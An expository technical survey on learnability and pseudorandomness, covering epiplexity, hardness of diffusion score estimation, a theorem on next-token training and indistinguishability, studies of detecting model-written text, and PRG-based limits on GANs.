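A model can have a high loss because the data are noise to it, or because they contain structure that it has not learned yet. Finzi and colleagues define two quantities to separate these. Imagine sending someone a dataset in two parts: a program that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the data encoded with those probabilities. The program must run within a time limit $T$. Let $P^*$ be the program that makes the total length smallest:

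$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\ \bigl\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\,\log\tfrac{1}{P(X)}\,\bigr\}$$

The length of the program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") of the data. It measures how much structure an observer with this time limit can usefully extract. The average length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a tiny one that treats every string as equally likely. A sequence that repeats 01 has very little of either.

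For a polynomial-time observer, PRG output is nearly the same as coin tosses in both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. An $n$-bit output has a time-bounded entropy of at least $n - 2 - n\varepsilon$ bits and an epiplexity of at most a constant plus $n\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage of any feasible distinguisher.

The proof counts how many strings a program can compress. To save $t$ bits on a string, the program must give it at least $2^t$ times its uniform probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so the program can save $t$ bits on at most a fraction $2^{-t}$ of all strings. It can save ten bits, for example, on at most one string in 1,024. A feasible test can check whether a string gets this saving, so the generator's outputs get it with probability at most $2^{-t} + \varepsilon$. Adding these probabilities for $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ limits the average saving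 to $2 + n\varepsilon$ bits.

A deterministic program cannot increase the Shannon entropy of its input, but a pseudorandom generator raises the time-bounded entropy from about the length of its seed to about the length of its output.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. This area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large when the loss falls steadily for a long time.

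### Data made by simple rules

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors, so there are 256 possible rules. They trained transformers of up to nine layers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps.

With rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the loss quickly fell to its minimum. With rule 30, which produces chaotic patterns, the loss did not fall. With rule 54, it kept falling slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs that generate the data are almost identical in length and speed.

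An ordinary program can compute the answer to the rule 30 task with 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, so the transformers' failure does not show that the task is hard in the cryptographic sense. The rows were unpredictable only for transformers of limited size that had to output the final row directly, without writing out the intermediate steps.

In a related experiment with rule 54, some models predicted only the row after 64 steps, while others wrote out every fourth row along the way. The direct models did better at small computing budgets. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. Until then, the models had to learn a collection of larger patterns and how they interact.

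Another experiment was closer to the problem of a secret seed. The researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the model. With $h$ cells hidden, the loss settled at $h$ bits, the lowest possible value. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with $h$, as it would if the network were checking every combination of hidden values. Five hidden cells have only 32 combinations, but a 128-bit seed has $2^{128}$, so a network that used the same method could never finish.

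### The order of the data

Time-bounded entropy, unlike Shannon entropy, can depend on the order in which an observer sees two pieces of data. Finzi and colleagues prove this for one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that match each $n$-bit input with a different $n$-bit output. The output has almost no time-bounded entropy given the input. If the best feasible method recovers the input from the output with probability $2^{-40}$, the input has at least 40 bits of time-bounded entropy given the output. The success probability must be negligible, so the difference between the two entropies eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\log n$ as $n$ grows. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for PRGs, where nearly every bit looks random.

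In experiments, transformers showed such a gap on eight steps of the cellular automaton rule 30, which some researchers conjecture is a one-way function. The transformers reached the lowest possible loss when they predicted the final row from the first, but not when they predicted the first row from the final one.

They also trained models of 1 million to 160 million parameters on records of chess games from the website Lichess. Some models were given the moves followed by the final board, so predicting the board required only keeping track of the pieces. Others were given the final board first and had to predict the moves that led to it. This order gave a higher loss but a higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, the two groups were equally good at chess puzzles, but the models given the board first were considerably better at judging which side was ahead. So a model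 can learn more from data that are harder to predict, though not from PRG output.

### Score estimation in diffusion models

Many image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. Training gradually adds noise to images until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse this process. This requires the score, the direction in which the probability of a noisy image rises fastest (formally, the gradient of the log density). Chen and colleagues showed in 2023 that accurate scores are enough to generate samples efficiently from almost any distribution. But Song (2024) proved in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* that for some distributions no efficient algorithm can learn accurate scores from samples, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard.

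The hard distributions are called Gaussian pancakes. Their points form an ordinary bell-curve cloud in $d$ dimensions, except along one secret direction, where they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers. Earlier work showed that telling this cloud from one without layers is as hard as worst-case lattice problems. This holds when the gap between layers shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the layers are not too thin. If the layers are exponentially thin, efficient algorithms can detect them.

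Song shows how to use a score estimator to tell the two clouds apart. The test runs the estimator on plain Gaussian points and compares its outputs with the plain cloud's own score, which has a simple formula. If the data came from the plain cloud, the outputs closely match that score. If the data came from the pancakes, there is a large mismatch. Otherwise the estimated scores would be accurate for both clouds, and a diffusion model using them would have to produce something close to both, which is impossible because the clouds are more than 1/2 apart in statistical distance. The estimator does not have to be very accurate, since an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log d}$ is small enough.

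As with the AES samples, only learning is hard. Standard networks can represent the score efficiently, and a polynomial number of samples is enough to find the secret direction by trying every possibility. Song also points out that a generator could ignore the layers and draw plain Gaussian points. Anyone who didn't know the secret direction could not tell the difference, so a model could fail to learn the score without the failure being visible in its samples.

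### How much ordinary text is like this?

Finzi and colleagues mention hashes and randomly generated API keys (passwords that programs use) as data with almost nothing to learn, but they do not measure how common such strings are in ordinary text. The harm from treating these strings as noise depends on the kind of string.

A randomly generated key is unpredictable even with unlimited computing time, so a model can do no better than treat it as noise the first time it appears. If the key appears again, the model can copy it.

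A hash is a short string computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters from a set of 16. When the hash comes after the file, a short program can compute it, so a model that guesses incurs 256 bits of avoidable loss, and anyone can check that its answer is wrong. When the hash comes first, it looks random, and using it to predict the file would require inverting the hash function. A model that has learned only the format then has a loss of 4 bits per character on the hash, and no feasible predictor is likely to do noticeably better.

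Ciphertext can produce a much larger gap. Suppose a message takes up 8 million bits, and a good language model could compress it to 1 million. Once the message is encrypted with a 128-bit key, an observer with unlimited time could find the key and encode the ciphertext in little more than 1 million bits, but a feasible model would need about 8 million.

Such strings don't make the text around them harder to predict. If one token in a thousand belonged to one, and the model's loss on each of those tokens were 10 bits higher than that of an observer with unlimited computing power, its average loss would rise by only 0.01 bits per token.

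Most of the information in ordinary text looks random to a model. Finzi and colleagues give formulas for estimating how much structure and how much apparent randomness a dataset contains, based on scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. With their figures for language, a trillion tokens would contain about 11 gigabytes of structure and 330 gigabytes of apparent randomness, even for arbitrarily large networks. In one set of images they measured, over 99% of the information was random, mainly the exact pixel values. These estimates cannot distinguish choices that were really unpredictable, such as which name a writer gave a character, from patterns that would take too much computation to find.

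Ordinary writing often has milder forms of this asymmetry. Finzi and colleagues quote OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. To predict the culprit's name when the book reveals it, a model has to solve the case, whereas the author may have chosen the murderer before starting to write. Teachers likewise often start from an answer and build an exam question around it. But people are meant to solve these puzzles, so finding the answer is far more like recovering five hidden cells than recovering a 128-bit seed.

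## Does next-token training make a model's text indistinguishable from its data?

A model with a low next-token loss could still write sentences or pages that differ from its training data, even if each word is plausible. In December 2025, Cao and Vempala proved that, for a certain kind of network, minimizing the loss prevents any difference that tests of limited size could detect in short stretches of text.

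### What the theorem says

The test cuts off a real document at some point. A distinguisher receives the text before the cut and the next $k$ tokens, which come either from the document or from the model. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "yes" in the two cases, averaged over documents and cutting points.

A model whose loss is close enough to the minimum passes every such test. If its loss is $\delta$ nats per token above the minimum (one nat is about 1.44 bits), Pinsker's inequality limits the advantage on windows of $k$ tokens to $\sqrt{k\delta/2}$, however much computing time the distinguisher has. For example, an excess of 0.002 nats per token limits the advantage on 10-token windows to 0.1. But nobody knows the minimum for real text, so nobody can check whether a model is this close to it.

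Cao and Vempala's theorem avoids the problem by looking at how much the loss falls when the network gets slightly larger. It concerns recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one token at a time and carry information forward in a fixed set of memory nodes. Someone first chooses the window length $k$, a target advantage $\varepsilon$, and limits on the size and running time of the distinguishers. The procedure is then:

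1. Find the RNN with the lowest loss among all those within a certain size and running time.
2. Do the same with slightly higher limits.
3. If the loss fell by less than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$ nats per token, keep the first RNN. Otherwise, raise the limits again.

No distinguisher within the chosen limits has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ against the RNN that this procedure returns. With probability at least 0.9, the first two sizes are enough. The final network's size is polynomial in $k$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the distinguishers, and does not depend on the length of the documents.

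### Turning a distinguisher into a better model

The proof shows that anyone who can tell the model's text from real text can use the difference to improve the model. Suppose a distinguisher $d$ answers 1 more often on the model's continuations than on real ones, with advantage $a$. The improved model makes the continuations that $d$ flags a little less likely. If $q(w \mid s)$ is the old probability of a block $w$ of $k$ tokens after the text $s$, the new one is

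$$q'(w \mid s) = \frac{q(w \mid s)\,e^{-a\,d(s,w)}}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose that after any text, $d$ flags 30% of the model's continuations and 20% of the real ones, so $a = 0.1$. The new model multiplies the probability of each flagged continuation by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The share of flagged continuations falls from 30% to 27.9%. The log-probability of real text rises by an average of 0.009 nats per block.

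In general, the log-probability of a real block changes by $-a\,d - \log Z$. Because $\log Z \le Z - 1$ and $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$, the term $-\log Z$ is at least $a$ times the rate at which $d$ flags the model's text, minus $a^2/2$. The term $-a\,d$ averages to $-a$ times the rate at which $d$ flags real text. The two rates differ by $a$, so the average gain per block is at least $a^2 - a^2/2 = a^2/2$.

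The windows in a document overlap, so the new model cannot adjust them all at once. There are $k$ ways to cut the document into consecutive blocks, depending on where the first block starts, and in at least one of them the average advantage is $a$ or more. The new model adjusts the blocks in that one. A document of $n$ tokens has at least $n/(2k)$ blocks, so the loss falls by at least $a^2/(4k)$ per token.

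Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, had already proved a version for distinguishers that look at one token at a time. They wanted to explain why generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a distinguisher, had worked well for images but not for text. They argued that ordinary loss minimization already does the same job more directly. For one common type of model, the probability of a text $x$ is proportional to $e^{\langle\theta, f(x)\rangle}$, where $f(x)$ is a list of features and $\theta$ their weights. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to each weight is then exactly the advantage of that feature as a distinguisher. For instance, if the word "the" is too rare in the model's text, counting it helps distinguish that text from the data, and raising its weight lowers the loss. When training brings every derivative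 to zero, none of the features distinguishes the model's text from the data.

### When the loss stops falling

The theorem doesn't require training to find a distinguisher. Suppose the best RNN at one size still had a distinguisher with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The reweighted model would fit within the next size and have a loss lower by more than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$, and the best RNN at that size would have a loss at least as low. So if the best loss falls by less than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$ from one size to the next, no such distinguisher exists.

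The loss can fall by a large amount only a limited number of times. A model that gives each of the $|\Sigma|$ possible tokens the same probability has a loss of $\ln|\Sigma|$, and no loss can go below zero, so at most $4k\ln|\Sigma|/\varepsilon^2$ size steps can each lower the loss by $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$. Cao and Vempala pick the starting step at random from a range ten times that long, so two sizes are usually enough.

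This argument only works if the reweighted model belongs to the family that training searches. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrate the failure with a model in which every age from 0 to some maximum is equally likely. The maximum with the lowest loss is the age of the oldest living person, 119 when they wrote, because any lower maximum would give that person's age a probability of zero. In the resulting model, about one person in six is at least 100 years old, which makes it easy to tell from the real population. The reweighted model that would correct this error is outside the family, so a distinguisher still exists even when the loss is as low as the family allows.

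Much of Cao and Vempala's proof therefore shows that an RNN can carry out the reweighting. At each step, they copy only the old network's memory nodes and reuse the rest, so the size grows with the square of the number of steps. The obvious construction, which puts two full copies of the old network inside the new one, would double the size at every step.

Reweighting increases the running time because the formula for $q'$ gives the probability of a whole block, but the model has to produce one token at a time. To find the probability of the next token, it adds up the reweighted probabilities of every possible block that starts with that token. With $k = 10$, there are 1,024 possible blocks for a vocabulary of two symbols and about $10^{47}$ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

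### The bounds for ten tokens and an advantage of 0.1

In the easiest case, a two-symbol alphabet, with $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the procedure stops when a step lowers the loss by less than $0.01/40 = 0.00025$ nats per token. At most 2,772 steps can lower the loss by more than that, so the starting step is a random number between about 2,773 and 30,498.

At step $i$, the network has $17(\ell + k)i^2$ nodes, where $\ell$ is the number of nodes in the largest distinguisher. For distinguishers of 1,000 nodes, that is between 130 billion and 16 trillion nodes. These numbers are huge but not absurd, given that the largest version of Llama 3, an openly available model, has 405 billion parameters. The comparison is loose, though, because parameters correspond to connections, which usually far outnumber nodes.

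Each step multiplies the limit on the RNN's running time by $8k|\Sigma|^k$, which here is 81,920. At step $i$, the RNN may run $81{,}920^{\,i-1}$ times as long as the slowest distinguisher, a factor between $10^{13{,}600}$ and $10^{150{,}000}$. With 50,000 tokens instead of two symbols, even the low end of this range is above $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. In the theorem's notation, the factor for two symbols is $(k2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)}$, so doubling the window $k$ or halving the advantage $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples its number of digits.

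These limits also affect how to interpret a flat loss curve. From one step to the next, the network grows by less than a tenth of a percent, but its permitted running time grows 81,920-fold. Making a real model slightly larger and seeing almost no improvement is therefore not the theorem's check, because the reweighted model might need far more running time than the larger model has.

Cao and Vempala think exponential time is unavoidable for some data, such as the factoring prompt, where even a small distinguisher can catch a wrong answer. For more structured data, they suggest that known shortcuts such as dynamic programming could replace enumerating every block. The figures above come from the general proof, so a particular corpus might need far less.

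### Where the theorem and real models part

The theorem covers only RNNs, but nearly all deployed language models are transformers. This matters because the proof needs a network that can take any number of internal steps before producing a token. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token unless it writes out intermediate steps, so it cannot run through an exponential number of continuations. The RNNs in the proof also store extremely precise numbers. A second version of the theorem limits the precision to a polynomial number of bits, but at $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is still billions of bits per node, whereas real networks typically use 16 or fewer.

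The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest possible loss. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it, and the results on pseudorandom functions show that for some data no efficient method can get close to that loss. The loss is also averaged over the true source, not over a finite corpus, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents training would need.

The theorem only covers tests that read a limited window, so a test that reads more text may do better. Suppose a test flags 55% of the model's 10-token windows and 45% of the real ones, an advantage of 0.1, which the theorem permits. If the flags were independent across windows, someone who counted them in 100 windows, or about 750 words, would identify the source correctly about 84% of the time.

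The hybrid argument does not prevent this, because an advantage of 0.1 is not negligible. The argument also requires the distinguisher to generate the model's text itself, which it cannot do because the model is larger than any distinguisher the theorem covers. Protecting a 750-word article would require setting $k$ to about 1,000, which would take a correspondingly enormous amount of time.

Finally, the theorem compares a model with the data it was trained to predict. But chatbot users see a model that developers have trained further for other goals, such as following instructions.

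### Telling model text from human text

Studies of deployed models give distinguishers whole articles or reviews instead of short continuations of real documents. They test whether these models write like people, a broader question than the theorem addresses.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked nine freelancers to judge whether a person or a model had written each of 300 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as *The New York Times*, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the other half to the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers received no training or feedback. Four rarely used language models or never used them for writing, and they did little better than chance, although they were confident in their answers. The other five often used models for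 writing or editing, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detection programs on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by each of four models. The passages ranged from product reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of about 970. The research institute Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words, with newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

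A detector's advantage is the share of model text it flags minus the share of human text it flags. The table uses Epoch AI's results for text requested with plain prompts, and Jabarian and Imas's results at a fixed cutoff score of 0.5.

| Judge | Model text flagged | Human text flagged | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people without writing experience with models (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | 52% | 0.05 |
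| Five frequent users, average on the first 60 articles (Russell and colleagues) | 93% | 3% | 0.89 |
| Majority vote of those five, all 300 articles (Russell and colleagues) | 99.3% | 0% | 0.99 |
| Pangram (Jabarian and Imas) | 97–99% | 0% | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPTZero (Jabarian and Imas) | 97–99.8% | 0.7% | 0.96–0.99 |
| Pangram (Epoch AI) | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Originality.ai (Epoch AI) | 99.7% | 3.8% | 0.96 |

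Some of these figures probably overstate how well the detectors work. About half of Jabarian and Imas's human passages came from novels published before 2000, and some had such old-fashioned punctuation that a whole excerpt counted as one sentence. A program can distinguish such prose from a modern chatbot's without detecting anything specific to machine writing. But the detectors also did well on news and blogs, and Epoch AI's human authors were more recent.

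Short texts are harder to classify. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human text, depending on the genre, and missed at most 7% of model text, except in a very small sample of news items, where it missed more. GPTZero missed up to 20% of one model's restaurant reviews. Accuracy also depends on the quality of the detector. An older open-source detector, trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, even with cutoffs chosen for each genre.

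The result also depends on the prompt. When Epoch AI's models imitated particular authors, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages. So the detectors partly recognize a default style, which a model does not use in every context.

Russell and colleagues asked their judges to explain each decision. The frequent users often pointed to words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and to formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that journalists repeat "says" where models switch to "notes" or "explains". The inexperienced judges tended to treat any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine. They also expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the reverse is true. These judges found the machine-written articles nearly indistinguishable from the human ones, while the frequent users easily identified the same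 articles.

### Telling one model from another

If two models both matched human text perfectly, their outputs would also be indistinguishable from each other. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to several models, collected 11,000 responses from each, and trained a classifier on 10,000 of them to identify the source. On the remaining responses, the classifier identified which of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek wrote each one with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

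They repeated the experiment with four base models, which have only had next-token training, so this test comes much closer to the theorem's conditions. Accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama and Qwen were the hardest pair to separate, at 81.7%.

With two sources, an accuracy of 81.7% means an advantage of $2 \times 0.817 - 1 = 0.634$. If the same classifier were run on human text, its rate of answering "Llama" would differ from its rate for at least one of the models by 0.317 or more, because the two models' rates are 0.634 apart. So a feasible test could tell at least one of these base models' text from human text with an advantage of about 0.3 or more, whichever body of human text is used. This does not quite show that the model failed to match its own training data, since the two models learned from different collections. It also does not show how much of the difference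 came from how the researchers sampled the text.

Models with more in common were harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and was 63.1% for the 14- and 32-billion versions alone. These models had been post-trained, but models in a family typically share their training data and methods.

The classifier's accuracy rose with the length of the text and leveled off at around 256 tokens. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each response, the accuracy barely dropped, so most of the signal is in the word frequencies. A test that counts words is about as simple as a distinguisher can be, and it would barely be able to tell a model's text from its data if the model had the lowest loss in a rich enough family.

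### What post-training and decoding change

Post-training is the most obvious reason why a chatbot's text differs from the corpus. Developers typically train the base model on example conversations and then reward answers that people or programs rate highly. Many methods also penalize the model for moving too far from where it started. If $q$ is the starting model, $r(x)$ the reward for an answer $x$ and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

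$$q^*(x) \propto q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Cao and Vempala's proof uses the same kind of reweighting, but to reduce the probability of text that a distinguisher can separate from the corpus. Post-training makes rewarded text more likely, whether or not it resembles the corpus.

Suppose 20% of a base model's answers end with a summary, the same share as in human text. If training on raters' preferences doubles the relative weight of those answers, the share rises to 33%, and a test that looks for a closing summary has an advantage of 0.13. Any other trait that the reward favors can also help a test tell the model's text from human text.

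Sun and colleagues found signs of this in the first token of responses, which was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy among chatbots and other instruction-trained models. Those models often open with set phrases such as "Certainly!" They could also tell the base version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from its instruction-trained version 96.8% of the time. Differences in subject matter may explain part of that accuracy, because the study generally had base models continue web pages and instruction-trained models answer chat requests.

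Decoding, the way a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities, also changes the text. Many programs use a setting called temperature. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At $T = 0.7$, which Jabarian and Imas used, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 57%, 28% and 15%, so likely tokens appear more often than they would under the model's original probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Russell and colleagues used greedy decoding for three of their five sets of articles.

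Some detectors test for this kind of predictability. GPTZero, for example, uses a text's perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns its words lower probability, and how much the perplexity varies through the text.

Yet Sun and colleagues' classifier could hardly detect the decoding method. Given responses from one instruction-trained Llama model, it distinguished greedy decoding from ordinary random sampling with only 59.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The two are statistically very different for long answers, because greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Anyone with the prompt and the model's weights could rerun the model with greedy decoding and compare the answers. The classifier had neither, so its low accuracy is little evidence of how well a test with both could do. It does suggest that decoding explains only a small part of the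 differences the same classifier easily found between chatbots.

### The 2023 debate on whether detection is possible

Before these studies appeared, researchers had argued about whether detection could work even in principle. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on every detector. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random piece of model text a higher score than a random piece of human text. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If $V$ is the statistical distance between the two sources, then

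$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac12 + V - \frac{V^2}{2}.$$

For $V = 0.1$, the best possible detector scores 0.595, which would be too low to support an accusation. They argued that better models could produce text closer to human text, making detection unreliable, leaving aside watermarks added by developers.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the distance depends on how much text the detector sees. Unless the two sources are identical, the distance between collections of $n$ independent samples from each approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. For example, if a detector has to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, seeing 100 tosses instead of one raises the upper limit on its AUROC from 0.595 to about 0.95.

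The two results are compatible. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, points out that the pessimistic argument leaves out the length of the text and the possibility of collecting several samples. An online shop can examine hundreds of reviews from one account, whereas a teacher may have a single short answer. Whether the pessimistic case applies also depends on the distance between current models and human writers, which neither theorem provides. The detectors' later results show that this distance is close to 1 for plainly requested passages of a few hundred words, because a test with an advantage of 0.97 proves that the distance is at least 0.97.

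Both sides described the best possible detector, with unlimited computing time and full knowledge of both sources. A feasible detector can fail even when the sources' distributions of text are far apart. Suppose a program ran a perfect model of human writing but drew its random choices from a secure pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed. It could produce at most $2^{128}$ different answers to a prompt, far fewer than people could write, but no feasible detector would distinguish its answers from human ones.

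## Can a generator pass every feasible test and still be wrong?

A perfect writing model would pass every feasible test but leave out almost everything that people could write if its randomness came from a pseudorandom generator (PRG) with a 128-bit seed. The PRG in that example is in the software around the model, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* that a small neural network can have the same flaw in its own weights.

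The theorem concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images. The discriminator scores how real each sample looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to widen the gap between its average scores for real and generated samples, and adjusts the generator to narrow it. In theory, the generator succeeds when no discriminator of the permitted size gives real and generated samples different average scores.

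### Measuring how wrong a generator is

Much of the earlier theory was about whether training reaches that point. Chen and colleagues asked whether a generator that reached it would have learned the true distribution. They measured its error by Wasserstein distance. If two distributions are heaps of sand, this is the smallest average distance the grains must move to turn one heap into the other. If one source always gives 0 and another always gives 0.01, their statistical distance is 1, the maximum, but their Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. So a generator whose pictures are all very slightly too bright is still close to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance.

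The Wasserstein distance also equals the largest gap in average score between the two distributions, taken over all scoring functions whose score changes by at most 1 when the input moves a distance of 1. Exponentially large discriminators can approximate all such functions, so if none of them could distinguish a generator's output from real data, the generator would have learned the distribution. Real discriminators are far smaller, but the generator is small too, so one might expect a discriminator somewhat larger than the generator to be enough.

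Chen and colleagues proved that if local pseudorandom generators exist, a generator can pass every feasible test and still be wrong. For a wide range of target distributions, there is a generator of constant depth and polynomial size whose output is at least a fixed Wasserstein distance from the target. No discriminator with polynomial size, depth and steepness of scores can find more than a negligible gap between the two, even if it is much bigger and deeper than the generator. The target is still within reach, because another small network generates it perfectly.

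The target distribution has to be diverse, meaning that no distribution on $2^m$ points comes close to it, where $m$ is the number of random inputs to the generator. For the uniform distribution over a 1,000-dimensional unit cube, this holds for $m$ up to about 2,900. Chen and colleagues expect any reasonable collection of real images to be diverse, because the images do not cluster around a few pictures.

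### Five seed bits for each output bit

In a local PRG, each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed is. Goldreich proposed the leading candidate in 2000. Its designer publishes a list of randomly chosen sets of seed positions, one set for each output bit. In a common version, each set has five positions, and the output bit is

$$x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3 \oplus x_4x_5,$$

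where $\oplus$ means addition modulo 2. Suppose the seed is 10110100 and the first set lists positions 2, 3, 6, 1 and 4. The seed bits there are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the sum is 0 + 1 + 1 + (1 × 1) = 3, and the first output bit is 1.

Without the product, Gaussian elimination would recover the seed. The product equals 1 a quarter of the time, so it acts like the errors in learning parity with noise (LPN). For long outputs, no rule that uses fewer than five seed bits is secure. In *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) report that earlier researchers found efficient tests that distinguish the output from random bits for every three-bit rule once the output is four times as long as the seed, and for every four-bit rule once it is 24 times as long.

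Locality lets a very simple network compute the PRG. If we write the bits as $+1$ and $-1$, addition modulo 2 becomes multiplication, and for two such numbers

$$x_1x_2 = |x_1+x_2| - |x_2|.$$

Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, so four can multiply two bits. Each output bit therefore needs only a constant-size network. A general PRG might need many layers, and its network version could be exponentially steep, meaning that a tiny change in the input causes an enormous change in the output. The theorem does not allow its discriminators to be that steep, so the result would be much less interesting if the generator were.

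The full generator works in three steps:

1. It pushes each of its $m$ Gaussian inputs through a steep ramp, which returns $+1$ or $-1$ unless the input is extremely close to zero.
2. It stretches these $m$ signs into a longer string with the local PRG.
3. It reads blocks of the string as binary fractions, which look like uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and feeds them to the network that generates the target.

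Apart from the rare inputs that land on the ramp, the generator has at most $2^m$ different outputs, so it cannot come close to a diverse target. If some discriminator could find a noticeable gap, we could attach the third step to its input and apply a cutoff to its score. This would give a polynomial-size circuit that distinguishes the PRG's output from random bits, which contradicts the assumption.

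### The experiment with the Tri-Sum-And rule

Chen and colleagues also tested the PRG against trained networks. They used the five-bit rule above, which they call Tri-Sum-And, to turn 50 random bits into 200. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons each, to tell these outputs from uniformly random strings. They used Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.001 and batches of 128. On test data, the discriminators' loss stayed higher than it would have been if they had always answered "50%".

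The two sources are nevertheless far apart. The PRG produces at most $2^{50}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings, and over 99% of all 200-bit strings differ from every PRG output in more than 40 places. With bits written as $+1$ and $-1$, the Wasserstein distance between the two sources is therefore above 12. For comparison, two random strings are typically about 20 apart.

At this size, a simple algebraic attack can also distinguish the PRG's output from a random string. Each seed bit appears in eight of the 200 products on average, and guessing its value makes those products linear. According to a bound that Yang and colleagues quote, guessing about seven well-chosen bits leaves a system that Gaussian elimination can solve. An attacker can try all 128 combinations of those bits, solve for a candidate seed each time, run the PRG on it and compare the result with the string. A random string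 matches some PRG output with probability at most $2^{-150}$, so the attack has an advantage of almost 1.

The attack uses the published list of positions, whereas the discriminators learned only from samples. But the theorem covers every discriminator of a given size, including one with the list built into its weights. So the experiment shows that ordinary training did not find a test, even though a fast one existed.

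Larger versions have also turned out weaker than their designers hoped. Yang and colleagues attacked parameters that earlier researchers had suggested for 128-bit security, with seeds of 512 to 4,096 bits, and estimated that $2^{68}$ to $2^{78}$ operations would break them. But at a modest stretch, the number of operations these attacks need still grows faster than any polynomial, which is all the theorem requires. Researchers have also proved that several broad families of algorithms cannot break Goldreich's construction. The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis does not refute the assumption, because an attack can be faster than exponential and still take more than polynomial time.

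### Why a proof without assumptions would be a breakthrough

Chen and colleagues' second theorem shows why an assumption would be hard to avoid. Suppose someone wrote down a generator with $m$ inputs and somewhat more than $m\log m$ outputs, and proved, without assumptions, that no discriminator of constant depth and size slightly more than linear in the number of outputs could tell its samples from uniform ones. That proof would also settle a question about circuits.

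Once the generator's inputs and outputs are converted to bits, we can define the problem of deciding whether a given string is one of its outputs. If the string comes from the generator half the time and is random otherwise, the right answer is always "yes" in the first case and almost always "no" in the second, so a circuit that did noticeably better than guessing would be a distinguisher. Two ReLU neurons can imitate a threshold gate, so any small threshold circuit can be written as a small ReLU network, and the proof would rule it out as a distinguisher. The proof would therefore give an explicit problem that small threshold circuits cannot solve noticeably better than guessing. The problem is in NP, because anyone who has the seed can quickly check a "yes".

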